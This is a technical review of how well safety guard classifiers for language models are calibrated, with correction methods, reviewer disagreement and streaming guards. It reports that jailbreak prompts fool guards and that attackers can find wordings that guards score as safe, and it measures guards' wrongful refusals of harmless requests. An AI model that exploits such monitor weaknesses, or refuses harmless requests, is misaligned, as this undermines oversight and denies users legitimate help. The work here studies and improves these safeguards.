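Liu and colleagues tested whether calibration holds when the inputs change, using 602 jailbreak prompts and responses from HarmBench. The ECE ranged from 0.349 to 0.693 on the prompts and from 0.121 to 0.308 on the responses. They suggest that calibration was worse on the prompts because jailbreaking moves them further from the training data than it moves the responses.

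A simpler explanation may be that the prompt and response tests contain different mixes of safe and unsafe items. HarmBench's prompts are all attempts to obtain something harmful, so the prompt test probably contains only unsafe items, and a high ECE again means that the guards missed many of them. The responses include refusals as well as harmful answers. The test shows that jailbreaks fool these guards, but it is weak evidence that the guards are worse calibrated on prompts than on responses.

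Liu and colleagues emphasise WildGuard's result on the jailbreak prompts, an F1 score of 92.8 with an ECE of 0.349. These figures are hard to reconcile with overconfidence. An F1 score of 92.8 means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts are wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the error rate. At least 0.215 of the 0.349 would therefore have to come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied.

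WildGuard may have classified the jailbreaks correctly but with low confidence, which would be surprising because its confidence on ordinary prompts was mostly above 0.9. Alternatively, the two figures may come from slightly different calculations. In either case, the 0.349 is not a good example of overconfidence.

Liu and colleagues then measured ECE separately for responses from each of ten models. HarmBench-Mistral's ECE was 0.030 on responses from Qwen and 0.301 on those from Solar. WildGuard's ranged from 0.092 for Qwen to 0.373 for Koala. They suggest that guards do worse when their training data contained responses from only one model. The averages over the ten models are consistent with this. WildGuard and the two HarmBench classifiers, which were trained on responses from many models, averaged about 0.19 to 0.20, while the Llama Guards and Aegis-Guards averaged 0.25 to 0.32. The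 HarmBench classifiers had a further advantage because their developers had used the same data as a validation set.

These subsets contain only 33 to 69 responses each, so smaller differences could easily be due to chance. For a guard that is right 70% of the time, the accuracy measured on Solar's 45 responses would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

Pooling responses from different models can hide calibration errors. Aegis-Guard-P had an ECE of 0.121 on all the jailbreak responses together, but its ECE on the ten subsets ranged from 0.174 to 0.363. Chance inflates the subset figures, but the guard may also be overconfident about some models' responses and underconfident about others'. An operator runs a guard on one assistant's responses, so the pooled figure may be too optimistic.

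### Llama Guard 3 in all three studies

Llama Guard 3 has an average ECE of 0.161 on prompts and 0.240 on responses in the first audit, 0.155 in Hu's, and 0.095 in *Safety Reconstructed*. Its ECE varies more between datasets within a single study than these averages vary between studies. It ranges from 0.076 on SimpleSafetyTests to 0.334 on Aegis in the first audit, and from 0.025 on the responses to XSTest's prompts to 0.266 on BeaverTails in *Safety Reconstructed*.

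The labels account for some of this variation. The Aegis dataset has a "Needs Caution" category for uncertain cases, which evaluators must count as either safe or unsafe. To check his own labels, Hu had two language models from different companies judge 25 items from each of six datasets. They disagreed with Aegis's official labels on about four or five of the 25 items, more than on any other dataset, although they nearly always agreed with each other. A sample of 25 is small, but if a fifth of a dataset's labels are doubtful, a guard with sensible scores could still have a high ECE on that dataset.

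Five datasets appear in both the first audit and *Safety Reconstructed*, which allows a direct comparison of the ECEs for two guards.

| Dataset | Llama Guard 3, Liu and colleagues | Llama Guard 3, *Safety Reconstructed* | WildGuard, Liu and colleagues | WildGuard, *Safety Reconstructed* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.139 | 0.071 | 0.338 | 0.206 |
| ToxicChat | 0.145 | 0.077 | 0.198 | 0.080 |
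| XSTest | 0.139 | 0.077 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| BeaverTails | 0.323 | 0.266 | 0.232 | 0.127 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.253 | 0.074 | 0.233 | 0.060 |

The largest gap is on SafeRLHF, where the two studies used different items. Liu and colleagues drew 2,000 at random from the test set. *Safety Reconstructed* kept only prompts that had both a safe and an unsafe response, then sampled 1,000 prompt-response pairs. The contrast between the responses may have made these items easier to classify. If so, the filtering cut the ECE of both guards by more than two thirds.

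Filtering can't explain the gap on XSTest, where both studies appear to have used all 450 prompts. The studies must have differed in the instructions given to the guard, the software settings or the ECE calculation. *Safety Reconstructed* reports an F1 score of 88.4 for Llama Guard 3 on XSTest, so at most 11.7% of its verdicts were wrong. At that error rate, overconfidence alone could not produce the ECE of 0.139 in the first audit. Either Llama Guard 3 made more mistakes in that audit, or some of its correct verdicts had low confidence.

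The two studies do agree on which guard is better calibrated on each dataset. Llama Guard 3 has the lower ECE on OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat, and WildGuard has the lower ECE on the other three. Published figures may help an operator choose a guard for a particular kind of content, but they would still need labelled examples from their own traffic to learn how reliable a score of 0.9 is.

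## Correcting miscalibrated scores after training

An operator can correct a guard model's scores without retraining the model, using a formula that turns each score into a new one. The formula takes almost no compute.

Most of these formulas are simplest in log-odds. If p is the unsafe probability, its log-odds are z = ln(p / (1 − p)). For a guard that answers with label tokens, z is u − s, the logit of the unsafe token minus the logit of the safe token. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and a score of 0.99 has log-odds of 4.6.

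| Method | Corrected score | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | log-odds of z / T | labelled items |
| Platt scaling | log-odds of az + b | labelled items |
| Isotonic regression | a rising step function of the old score | many labelled items |
| Contextual calibration | log-odds of z − z₀, where z₀ is the guard's log-odds on empty input | none |
| Batch calibration | log-odds of z − z₁, where z₁ is the log-odds of the average score in a batch | unlabelled items |

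### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one positive number, the temperature. A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. Guo and colleagues tested several methods on neural networks and called temperature scaling the simplest, the fastest and often the most effective.

If a response has an unsafe probability of 0.99, a temperature of 3 reduces its log-odds from 4.6 to 1.53, which corresponds to a probability of 0.82. At a threshold of 0.5, the response is still classified as unsafe, because dividing the log-odds by a positive number doesn't change their sign. At a threshold of 0.9, the operator would have blocked the response before the correction but now lets it through. To keep the old decisions, the operator would have to lower the threshold to 0.675, which is what 0.9 becomes at this temperature.

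To fit T, one picks the value with the lowest log loss on labelled items that the guard did not see in training. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) formulates this as a convex optimisation problem, which a computer can solve easily. A simple case can be worked out by hand. If a guard gives every verdict a confidence of 0.99 but only 82% are right, the best temperature is about 3, because that turns 0.99 into 0.82. With only 100 labelled items, though, the measured accuracy could easily be off by 7.5 percentage points, and the fitted temperature could be anywhere from about 2.1 to 4.3.

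The main weakness of temperature scaling is that it cannot move a score across 0.5. If 1% of the traffic is unsafe and only 11% of a guard's flags are correct, the flagged items will still score above 0.5 after scaling.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) shows how much the choice between temperature scaling and Platt scaling can matter, although it tested small language models' stated confidence in their answers, not the scores of guards. On three of its four tests, the uncorrected ECE was above 0.5. Temperature scaling left it between 0.245 and 0.304, while Platt scaling reduced it to between 0.008 and 0.036. The models were probably right on far fewer than half of those questions, so their confidence had to fall below 0.5 to be calibrated. On the fourth test, where the uncorrected ECE was 0.176, the two methods did about equally well.

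### Platt scaling

Platt scaling adds a shift, b, so it can correct a guard that leans towards one verdict. Temperature scaling is the special case in which b is 0 (Roitman, 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*).

Suppose that 50% of the items a guard scores 0.9 are unsafe, and 2% of the items it scores 0.1 are unsafe. The high scores are too extreme and the low ones aren't extreme enough, so no single temperature can correct both. Platt scaling fits both exactly with slope a = 0.89 and intercept b = −1.95. A score of 0.5 then becomes 0.125, so verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 can change.

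If the scores of safe and unsafe items don't overlap in a small fitting sample, the log loss keeps improving as the slope *a* grows, and the corrected scores approach 0 and 1. To prevent this, Platt replaced the labels 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme targets. With 10 unsafe and 90 safe items, the targets are 11/12 for unsafe items and 1/92 for safe ones. *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* (Lin et al., 2007) gives a fitting algorithm that avoids numerical problems in Platt's original.

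The shift also depends on the base rate of the fitting data, so a correction fitted on a balanced benchmark needs the base-rate adjustment described earlier before use on ordinary traffic.

Scores can also have a low ECE after Platt scaling and still carry little information. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) fitted four methods on 1,000 labelled items from each of nine datasets. Platt scaling often reduced a variant of the ECE from above 0.4 to below 0.03, but the Brier scores stayed high. The paper favours temperature scaling because it preserves the ranking, but that can't be the whole reason, since Platt scaling also preserves it whenever a is positive. A nearly flat Platt curve would better explain the low ECE and high Brier scores, because if the original scores are uninformative, the best curve gives every item roughly the base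 rate.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that the risk never falls as the score rises. It starts from the observed frequency of unsafe items at each score and averages neighbours that are in the wrong order. Suppose a guard assigns each of the scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to 20 items, and the shares of those items that are unsafe are 0, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.70. The second and third shares are out of order, so both are replaced by their average, and the corrected scores are 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.70.

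Isotonic regression can repair any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, but *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that it overfits more easily. In the example, none of the 20 items were unsafe, so the method assigns a probability of exactly 0, even though that result is compatible with a true risk of up to 14%. A single unsafe item with that score would make the log loss infinite. The method also assigns the same probability to some items that the guard had scored differently. In all four tests in *Wired for Overconfidence*, isotonic regression had a higher ECE than Platt scaling.

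*ConformalGuard* (2026) observes that isotonic regression is just a lookup table when a guard produces only a few different scores, such as a stated confidence from 1 to 10. The table can give each score a sensible probability, but it can't separate items with the same score.

### Corrections without labels

Contextual calibration divides the probability of each verdict by the probability the guard assigns to that verdict on an empty prompt, then rescales the two results to sum to 1. Aegis-Guard-D assigns an empty prompt an unsafe probability of about 0.71, so after the correction, an unsafe score of 0.80 becomes 0.62.

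Contextual calibration treats empty input as neutral, so it assumes that an unbiased model should give each label the same probability. This suits sorting film reviews into positive and negative, but not safety classification, because a good guard model should give a blank prompt a near-zero probability of being unsafe. WildGuard correctly gives it 0.005. Contextual calibration treats that score as a strong bias and multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199, which raises a real prompt's score from 0.02 to 0.80.

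Liu and colleagues concluded that contextual calibration works well for prompts, because it lowered the average ECE of five of the six guards they tested. But those averages include the two all-unsafe prompt datasets, where any shift towards "unsafe" looks like an improvement. The prompt columns below exclude those two datasets. The middle column gives the probability of "safe" when both the prompt and the response are blank.

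| Guard | ECE on prompts, before | After | "Safe", blank conversation | ECE on responses, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.197 | 0.178 | 73.1% | 0.227 | 0.191 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.207 | 0.220 | 99.2% | 0.232 | 0.302 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.192 | 0.199 | 98.8% | 0.240 | 0.306 |
| Aegis-Guard-D | 0.197 | 0.152 | 29.4% | 0.261 | 0.190 |
| Aegis-Guard-P | 0.155 | 0.157 | 53.1% | 0.194 | 0.200 |
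| WildGuard | 0.181 | 0.337 | 77.7% | 0.188 | 0.208 |
| HarmBench-Llama | | | 98.8% | 0.280 | 0.384 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | | | 91.7% | 0.178 | 0.265 |
| MD-Judge | | | 89.3% | 0.114 | 0.333 |

Only Llama Guard and Aegis-Guard-D improve, and they do so on both prompts and responses. Aegis-Guard-D, which wrongly leans towards "unsafe" on empty input, improves the most. The guards that assign a probability of about 0.9 or more to a blank conversation being safe all get clearly worse on responses.

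The results on the jailbreak prompts, which are probably all unsafe, fit this explanation. Contextual calibration lowered the ECE on these prompts for every guard except Aegis-Guard-D, whose ECE rose from 0.404 to 0.545. Aegis-Guard-D is also the only guard that the method pushes towards "safe".

Batch calibration uses the guard's average score over a batch of real, unlabelled items instead of its score on an empty input. This implicitly assumes that about half the batch is unsafe. If the average unsafe probability is 0.02 because nearly all the traffic is harmless, the method moves a score of 0.02 to 0.5 and a score of 0.1 to 0.84.

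In Liu and colleagues' tests, the effect of batch calibration depended on the share of unsafe items, as one would expect. On SafeRLHF responses, half of which are unsafe, it didn't raise the ECE of any of the nine guards. On WildGuard's responses, 17% of which are unsafe, it raised the ECE of seven. On SimpleSafetyTests, where every prompt is unsafe, it raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 0.076 to 0.249.

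### Two trials of temperature scaling

Liu and colleagues fitted one temperature per guard on XSTest's 450 prompts and applied it to all their other datasets. For Llama Guard, the average ECE on prompts fell from 0.285 to 0.263. That average includes XSTest itself, where the ECE fell from 0.205 to 0.094, and this accounts for most of the gain. Over the other six prompt datasets, the average fell only from 0.298 to 0.291. Without XSTest, three of the six guards improved on prompts and three got worse, all by 0.01 or less.

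On responses, eight of the nine guards improved, by up to 0.033. MD-Judge got worse on all four datasets, going from 0.114 to 0.145. It was one of the guards that were not overconfident before scaling, so using a temperature to lower its confidence made its calibration worse.

Hu got much larger gains with six general-purpose models. He pooled the items from seven benchmarks, fitted the temperature on a random half, tested it on the other half, and repeated this with 20 different splits.

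| Model | Temperature | A score of 0.99 becomes | ECE before | ECE after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.69 | 0.125 | 0.038 | 3.5× |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.68 | 0.169 | 0.037 | 5.0× |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.64 | 0.194 | 0.051 | 4.1× |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.69 | 0.198 | 0.035 | 6.0× |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.85 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 2.8× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.62 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 3.2× |

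Each half has about 700 items, on which even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.03 to 0.04, so most of these models ended up close to the best measurable result. The halves come from the same pool, so errors on different benchmarks can still cancel out. An operator who moderates only one kind of content might therefore see a smaller gain.

The obvious explanation for the gap between the trials is that Hu's fitting data matched his test data. We can partly check this using an appendix to the first audit, in which Liu and colleagues refitted the temperature for three guards on 100 examples from the WildGuardMix training set, then tested them on its test set.

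| Guard and task | ECE, uncorrected | Temperature from XSTest | Temperature from WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 0.286 | 0.260 | 0.199 |
| Llama Guard 2, prompts | 0.268 | 0.260 | 0.199 |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 0.205 | 0.204 | 0.164 |
| Llama Guard, responses | 0.142 | 0.140 | 0.116 |
| Llama Guard 2, responses | 0.128 | 0.136 | 0.098 |
| Llama Guard 3, responses | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.086 |

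Matching data helped in all six cases and turned two losses into gains. But it reduced the ECE only by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4, so matching alone can't explain the much larger reduction in Hu's trial.

Liu and colleagues also capped the temperature at 5, while five of Hu's six models needed a higher one, and their sample of 100 was small. The guards' errors were also lopsided. On the WildGuardMix prompts, Llama Guard missed 60.9% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 2.4% of safe ones, so its "safe" verdicts were right about 67% of the time and its "unsafe" verdicts about 93%. Temperature scaling lowers confidence in both verdicts by the same rule. Platt scaling might have done better, but neither trial included it.

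Hu didn't rescale his four dedicated guards, so there is no direct comparison between guards and general-purpose models. *Guarding the Meaning* reports that temperature scaling lowered the ECE of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. Training the guards to give paraphrases consistent scores worked about as well, without any later correction.

### Newer guards on unfamiliar inputs

Pham and colleagues tested corrections to the scores of their 2026 guard, UniGuard, on three benchmarks whose format it had not seen in training. ATBench contains records of AI agents using tools, while PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench supply a separate policy with each example. They fitted temperature scaling on a validation part of UniGuard's own training set. They also tested Thermometer, which trains a second model to predict a suitable temperature.

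| Correction | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.264 | 0.381 | 0.254 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.224 | 0.207 | 0.123 |
| Contextual calibration | 0.176 | 0.186 | 0.098 |
| Thermometer | 0.091 | 0.126 | 0.090 |
| Calibration objective during training | 0.079 | 0.100 | 0.059 |

The training objective, which penalises overconfidence twice as heavily as underconfidence, gave the lowest ECE on all three. Thermometer came fairly close, perhaps because a single temperature can't suit both a short prompt and a long record of tool use.

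Temperature scaling may not account for all of the difference in ECE. It can't change a verdict at a threshold of 0.5, so it shouldn't change the F1 score. Yet on PolicyGuardBench, F1 was 66.8 without correction and 64.7 with temperature scaling. The two sets of results may therefore come from different training runs.

The same paper shows that a guard's calibration can be much worse on unfamiliar data. Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, the guard UniGuard started from, had an ECE between 0.021 and 0.093 on eight ordinary prompt and response tests, but between 0.395 and 0.492 on the three unfamiliar benchmarks.

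### What a correction cannot do

Temperature scaling, contextual calibration, batch calibration and Platt scaling with a positive a all preserve the order of the scores. If a guard scores a harmless recipe 0.999 and a real threat 0.95, the recipe will still score higher after correction. The available trade-offs between misses and false alarms also stay the same, so an operator who already tunes a threshold on labelled traffic gains no accuracy from these methods.

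A correction also can't add information that the score lacks. In the earlier example, a guard gave 0.3 to both self-harm and fraud, but the true risks were 0.5 and 0.1. Any formula that uses only the score must give both groups the same corrected score. Separate corrections for each category would fix this and could improve the ranking, but each needs its own labelled items.

Corrections can also stop working when the data changes. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that a temperature fitted on one source of data often fails on another. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured this for models that classify satellite images. Temperatures fitted on clear images improved calibration on clear images, but on cloudy images one group of models had an average ECE of 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after.

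An operator can repair an outdated correction without new labels after some kinds of change but not others. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied classifiers that answer only when they are confident enough. When the mix of cases changed, precision fell to 0.753. Exact reweighting restored it to 0.935, but the classifier then answered fewer than half the cases. When the correct answers for the same inputs changed, reweighting did not help and only fresh labels did.

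A new safety policy can change the labels without changing the texts or their scores. For example, if an operator starts to allow questions about medication doses, those questions keep their old scores but are no longer labelled unsafe. Attackers can cause the same mismatch by finding a wording for harmful requests that the guard scores 0.02. The correction still maps that score to 0.02 because that was accurate for last month's traffic. Even regular checks may be slow to detect such changes. With 2,000 checks, the monitoring in *Available Guardrails* detected a 2.5% shift only 11.3% of the time.

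### Choosing a method

The amounts in this table are rules of thumb, since nobody seems to have compared all five methods on guard models with different amounts of data.

| Labelled data available | What to do |
|---|---|
| None | Use the scores only for ranking. Try contextual calibration only if the guard leans towards "unsafe" on empty input. |
| A public benchmark | Fit a temperature, and keep it only if it lowers the log loss on a second benchmark. |
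| 50 to 200 items from the operator's traffic | Fit a temperature, or only the shift b if the average score is clearly too high or too low. |
| Several hundred items, at least 50 of them unsafe | Use Platt scaling. |
| Several thousand items, hundreds of them unsafe | Compare isotonic regression with Platt scaling, and consider a separate correction for each harm category. |

Roitman also recommends refitting on 50 to 200 labelled items, and expects this to close 80% to 90% of the calibration gap. That looks optimistic for guard models, since Liu and colleagues removed 18% to 30% of the ECE with 100 matching examples.

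The number of unsafe items in the labeled sample matters more than the total. A random 1,000 items from traffic that is 1% unsafe will include about ten unsafe ones, which is too few to fit anything beyond a shift. The operator can get more unsafe items by having reviewers label high-scoring items more often, as long as the fit weights the items to correct for this oversampling. If reviewers label all 100 flagged responses from a day's traffic and 200 of the 9,900 that passed, each of the 200 has to count 49.5 times. Without the weights, the correction would be fitted to a base rate far above the real one.

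Whichever method the operator picks, they must test it on items that were not used to fit it. None of these methods guarantees a particular false-alarm rate at a threshold. Storing the raw score with the corrected one is also useful, because a new guard version, policy or assistant will require a new correction, which has to start from the raw score.

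## What a hard safety label leaves out

The methods in the previous section correct a guard model's scores to match labels of 0 or 1, which leave out two kinds of uncertainty. Reviewers can disagree about whether a finished response is unsafe, and nobody can be sure how a response will end while the assistant is still writing it. A clearer policy may settle a disagreement between reviewers, but finding out how a response ends requires waiting for more text.

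### Disagreement about finished responses

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, had five language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three small Qwen models) label responses about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails. Every pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the responses, including pairs from the same developer. A guard with hard labels must contradict one of the two models on each of those responses, so its average error rate against the pair is at least 5% to 10%. Stronger models might agree more often, but earlier studies that the paper cites found even more disagreement among people than among models.

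*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured disagreement among people. The benchmark tests guard models on rules drawn from AI regulations and policy documents in 13 language settings. Five language models labelled each item under a specific rule, and the researchers kept only the items on which at least four models agreed. Ten human annotators then judged each item in a sample of 1,040 after seeing its rule. On average, 81.6% of individual human verdicts matched the benchmark's label. The figure was 72.6% for responses, which the researchers wrote to be borderline.

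A guard that reproduced the benchmark's labels for those responses with complete confidence would have an ECE of 0 against the labels but 0.274 against the individual annotators' judgments.

Random mistakes don't seem to explain all of this disagreement. If every annotator had a 72.6% chance of matching the label on every response, a majority of the ten would match it on about 89% of responses. In fact, a majority matched it on 82.7%, and on the rest the annotators were tied or mostly rejected the label.

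Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three reasons for disagreement: reviewers misunderstand the task, the policy is vague, or people have different values. They found signs of all three in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated each of 350 conversations. Some raters judged the whole conversation, although the instructions asked only about the assistant's reply. Others disagreed about whether the assistant may change the subject after a harmful remark, which the policy didn't settle. Age groups also differed. When a user insisted that the Earth is flat and the assistant kindly changed the subject, millennial raters considered the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

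Why reviewers disagree affects whether a guard should aim to predict the share who say "unsafe". If 30% of reviewers misread the instructions, their votes are mistakes, and a guard that predicts them accurately learns to reproduce those mistakes. If reviewers disagree because the policy is vague, the operator can often clarify it. The share is most useful when reviewers understand the policy and still disagree, but even then it depends on which people the operator asks.

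### Calibration when reviewers disagree

Most datasets replace the reviewers' votes with the majority verdict. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) calls measuring calibration against that verdict "theoretically problematic" and argues that the ECE does not apply to tasks on which people inherently disagree.

Their argument starts from a classifier that predicts exactly how people would vote. Suppose 70% of reviewers would call each of 100 replies unsafe, and the classifier scores every reply 0.7. The majority label is "unsafe" for all 100, so the observed frequency of unsafe labels is 1 and the classifier's ECE is 0.30. A classifier that scores every reply 1.0 has an ECE of 0, although 30% of reviewers would disagree with it on each reply.

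Baan and colleagues tested this on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Its creators had picked sentence pairs on which earlier annotators disagreed. A classifier that reported the vote shares as its probabilities matched the majority label on every pair but had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model trained for the task, had a lower ECE of 0.14, even though it matched the majority label on only 74% of the pairs.

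This result seems to come from a mismatch between scores and labels rather than a fault in the ECE. A score of 0.7 is right for the verdict of one randomly chosen reviewer but too low for the majority verdict of a large panel. The ECE can test either probability if the labels record the event that the score is meant to predict.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, compute the ECE using one label per item, drawn at random in proportion to the votes. They repeat this 100 times and average the results. In the example above, about 70 of the 100 replies would be labelled "unsafe" each time. The guard with scores of 0.7 would have an ECE close to 0, and the guard with scores of 1.0 would have an ECE of about 0.30.

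The choice of label also affects recalibration. Tao and colleagues constructed a dataset with a group of items on which annotators split 70 to 30, and gave every item in that group the majority label. Temperature scaling then made the classifier more confident. Its ECE fell from 0.033 to 0.011 against majority labels but rose from 0.063 to 0.096 against randomly drawn votes.

Fitting a temperature to majority labels helped on real votes, but much less than fitting it to the votes themselves. The table gives the ECE against randomly drawn votes for two of their classifiers. CIFAR-10H is a set of small photographs with about 51 human labels each.

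| Temperature fitted to | CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (uncorrected) | 0.050 | 0.278 |
| majority labels | 0.043 | 0.106 |
| all the votes | 0.015 | 0.032 |
| one random vote per item | 0.015 | 0.028 |

One random vote per item worked as well as all the votes. An operator who can pay for 300 judgements could therefore have one reviewer label each of 300 replies, instead of three reviewers vote on each of 100. Single votes are noisier, but on average they match the share of reviewers who would say "unsafe", while majority verdicts exaggerate it. Majority verdicts are still the right labels if the guard's task is to predict what a panel would decide. Neither Baan and colleagues nor Tao and colleagues tested safety labels, so the size of these effects for guard models is unclear.

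A low ECE against any of these labels also doesn't show that a classifier can identify which items people disagree about. Baan and colleagues therefore compare each prediction with the votes on that item. With two labels, their measure is the difference between the score and the share of votes. Temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance from the votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, even though they chose the temperature on the test items themselves, which favoured scaling. Scaling removed some of the worst errors, but it also worsened predictions that had matched the votes well.

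That measure needs many votes per item. With a single vote, the expected absolute difference is smallest for a score of 0 or 1, the same problem that makes the ECE improper. The squared difference doesn't have this problem.

### The "controversial" label

Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", is a partial remedy for hard labels. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, it marks texts that models, rather than reviewers, labelled differently. The team split its training data in half. On each half it trained models with different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, so that some leaned towards "safe" and others towards "unsafe". These models then labelled the other half, and the team marked a text as controversial if the models' labels conflicted.

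The label therefore shows that a text is close to the models' dividing line. People may well disagree about many of the same texts, but the procedure doesn't check this.

Whether the middle label, "controversial", counts as unsafe or safe matters much more for prompts than for responses. This choice changes the F1 scores of the smallest Qwen3Guard by up to 13.9 points on the English prompt benchmarks, but by at most 2.4 points on the response benchmarks.

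A middle label such as "controversial" is also coarse. It may cover both a reply that 30% of reviewers would call unsafe and one that 70% would, and the operator can't treat them differently without a score.

### The risk of an unfinished response

While the assistant is still writing a response, how it will end is uncertain. Huang and colleagues write the continuation risk after k tokens as C_k. The same prefix can lead to a safe or an unsafe response, so C_k can be 0.3 even if the judge is always right and every reviewer agrees with it.

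Before the assistant has written anything, the risk is C_0, the probability that it will answer this prompt unsafely. Once the response is complete, the risk is 0 or 1. Until then, the risk at each step equals the average of the possible risks one token later, weighted by each token's probability. Suppose the assistant will begin with "Sorry" with probability 0.75, which lowers the risk to 0.1, or with "Sure" with probability 0.25, which raises it to 0.9. The risk before that token is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30.

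This gives a simple check on a guard meant to predict continuation risk. Its score may rise or fall during a single response, but the average over many fresh responses from the same assistant should stay level as the responses get longer. If the average rises steadily, the early scores are too low, the late ones are too high, or both.

Disagreement between reviewers can also affect this number through the judge. Suppose half of an assistant's possible endings are plain refusals, and 60% of reviewers would call each of the other endings unsafe. The continuation risk is 0.5 if the judge follows the majority of reviewers, but 0.3 if the judge is one randomly chosen reviewer. Kavumba and colleagues' definition can include such disagreement because it allows any score between 0 and 1, whereas Huang and colleagues' judge must give 0 or 1, which hides the disagreement.

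The same risk can also call for different responses. A risk of 0.5 might mean that half the possible endings are clearly unsafe and half are clearly safe, in which case a few more tokens may settle the question. It might also mean that reviewers would be evenly split over every possible ending, in which case a decision about the policy would help but more tokens wouldn't.

### Three ways to label a prefix

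To train a guard on unfinished responses, a developer has to label each prefix. The developer can copy the final verdict to every prefix, mark where the text first becomes unsafe, or estimate the continuation risk. The table shows how these labels differ for a response that turns out to be unsafe. The short opening and the announcement come from Kavumba and colleagues, but the risks are invented.

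| Text so far | Final verdict, copied back | Already unsafe? | Continuation risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| The assistant has announced dangerous instructions but not given any | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| The assistant has given the first dangerous instruction | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last risk is 1 because this judge calls a response unsafe if any part of it is. If the assistant had stopped after the announcement and refused, copying back the final verdict would have labelled both "The" and the announcement 0. The other two labels for those prefixes would not have changed.

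Kavumba and colleagues object to copying a full response's verdict back to its prefixes because this marks neutral openings such as "The" as unsafe whenever the response later becomes unsafe. Such a label is wrong as a judgment of the text so far. Whether it also harms a guard's training depends on where the responses come from, as explained below.

According to Kavumba and colleagues, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard learns to find the first point at which a response becomes unsafe. *FreoStream* builds on the smallest version of that guard, uses the largest one to label its training tokens, and likewise classifies each token as safe or unsafe.

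The exact point where a response becomes unsafe can be hard to find. Qwen's test set for this task marks a whole sentence, and Kavumba and colleagues note that the marked sentence usually begins with harmless words. A label attached to a particular token also can't be transferred directly to a guard that splits text into different tokens. Kavumba and colleagues add that developers find the point by sampling continuations and having a judge label them. If so, "already unsafe" may partly reflect what is likely to come next, which would make it less different from continuation risk than the table suggests.

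Sometimes even the meaning of the existing text depends on what follows. FreoStream gives the example of a reply about preventing overdoses, which a streaming guard may stop right after the words "how to overdose". To reduce such errors, FreoStream responds to an "unsafe" verdict by predicting the rest of the reply, reasoning about the whole, and judging again. It stops the reply only if the second verdict is also "unsafe". On four benchmarks of sensitive but harmless requests, the average rate of wrongful refusals was 28.4% for the original guard, 7.2% for FreoStream, and 28.7% for FreoStream without the second check.

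This supports the idea that streaming guards are less accurate because they judge a response before it is complete, but it doesn't prove it. A second check that can only cancel stops will reduce wrongful refusals almost regardless of how it works. Adding the check increased FreoStream's successful jailbreaks only from 12.0% to 12.5%, which suggests the check is fairly accurate. But the experiment removed the prediction and the reasoning together, so the reasoning alone might have been enough. A larger version of the original guard, which has no such check, wrongly refused only 11.4%.

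### The cost of a hard label

The cost of replacing a probability with a hard label follows from the expected Brier score derived earlier. If the true risk is c, a prediction of p adds (p − c)² to the unavoidable c(1 − c). A hard label of 0 therefore adds c², and a hard label of 1 adds (1 − c)². The better of the two adds

min(c, 1 − c)².

When the risk is 0.3, the better hard label is 0. Its expected Brier score is 0.30, which is 0.09 (0.3²) higher than the 0.21 expected from a prediction of 0.3.

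| True risk | Predicting the true risk | Better hard label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0196 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The same formula applies to disagreement about finished text if c is the share of reviewers who would say "unsafe". A middle label such as "controversial", scored as 0.5, would add only 0.04 when that share is 0.3 or 0.7, but 0.23 when it is 0.02 or 0.98. The label therefore has to be reserved for texts on which reviewers substantially disagree.

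Replacing the true risk with a hard label adds almost nothing to the expected Brier score when the risk is close to 0 or 1. If 95% of prefixes have a risk of 0.01 and 5% have a risk of 0.4, hard labels raise the average score by 0.0081, and nearly all of that increase comes from the 5%. The argument for probabilities therefore depends on how many prefixes have intermediate risks. Such prefixes are probably rare in ordinary traffic and more common near the beginning of replies to harmful requests.

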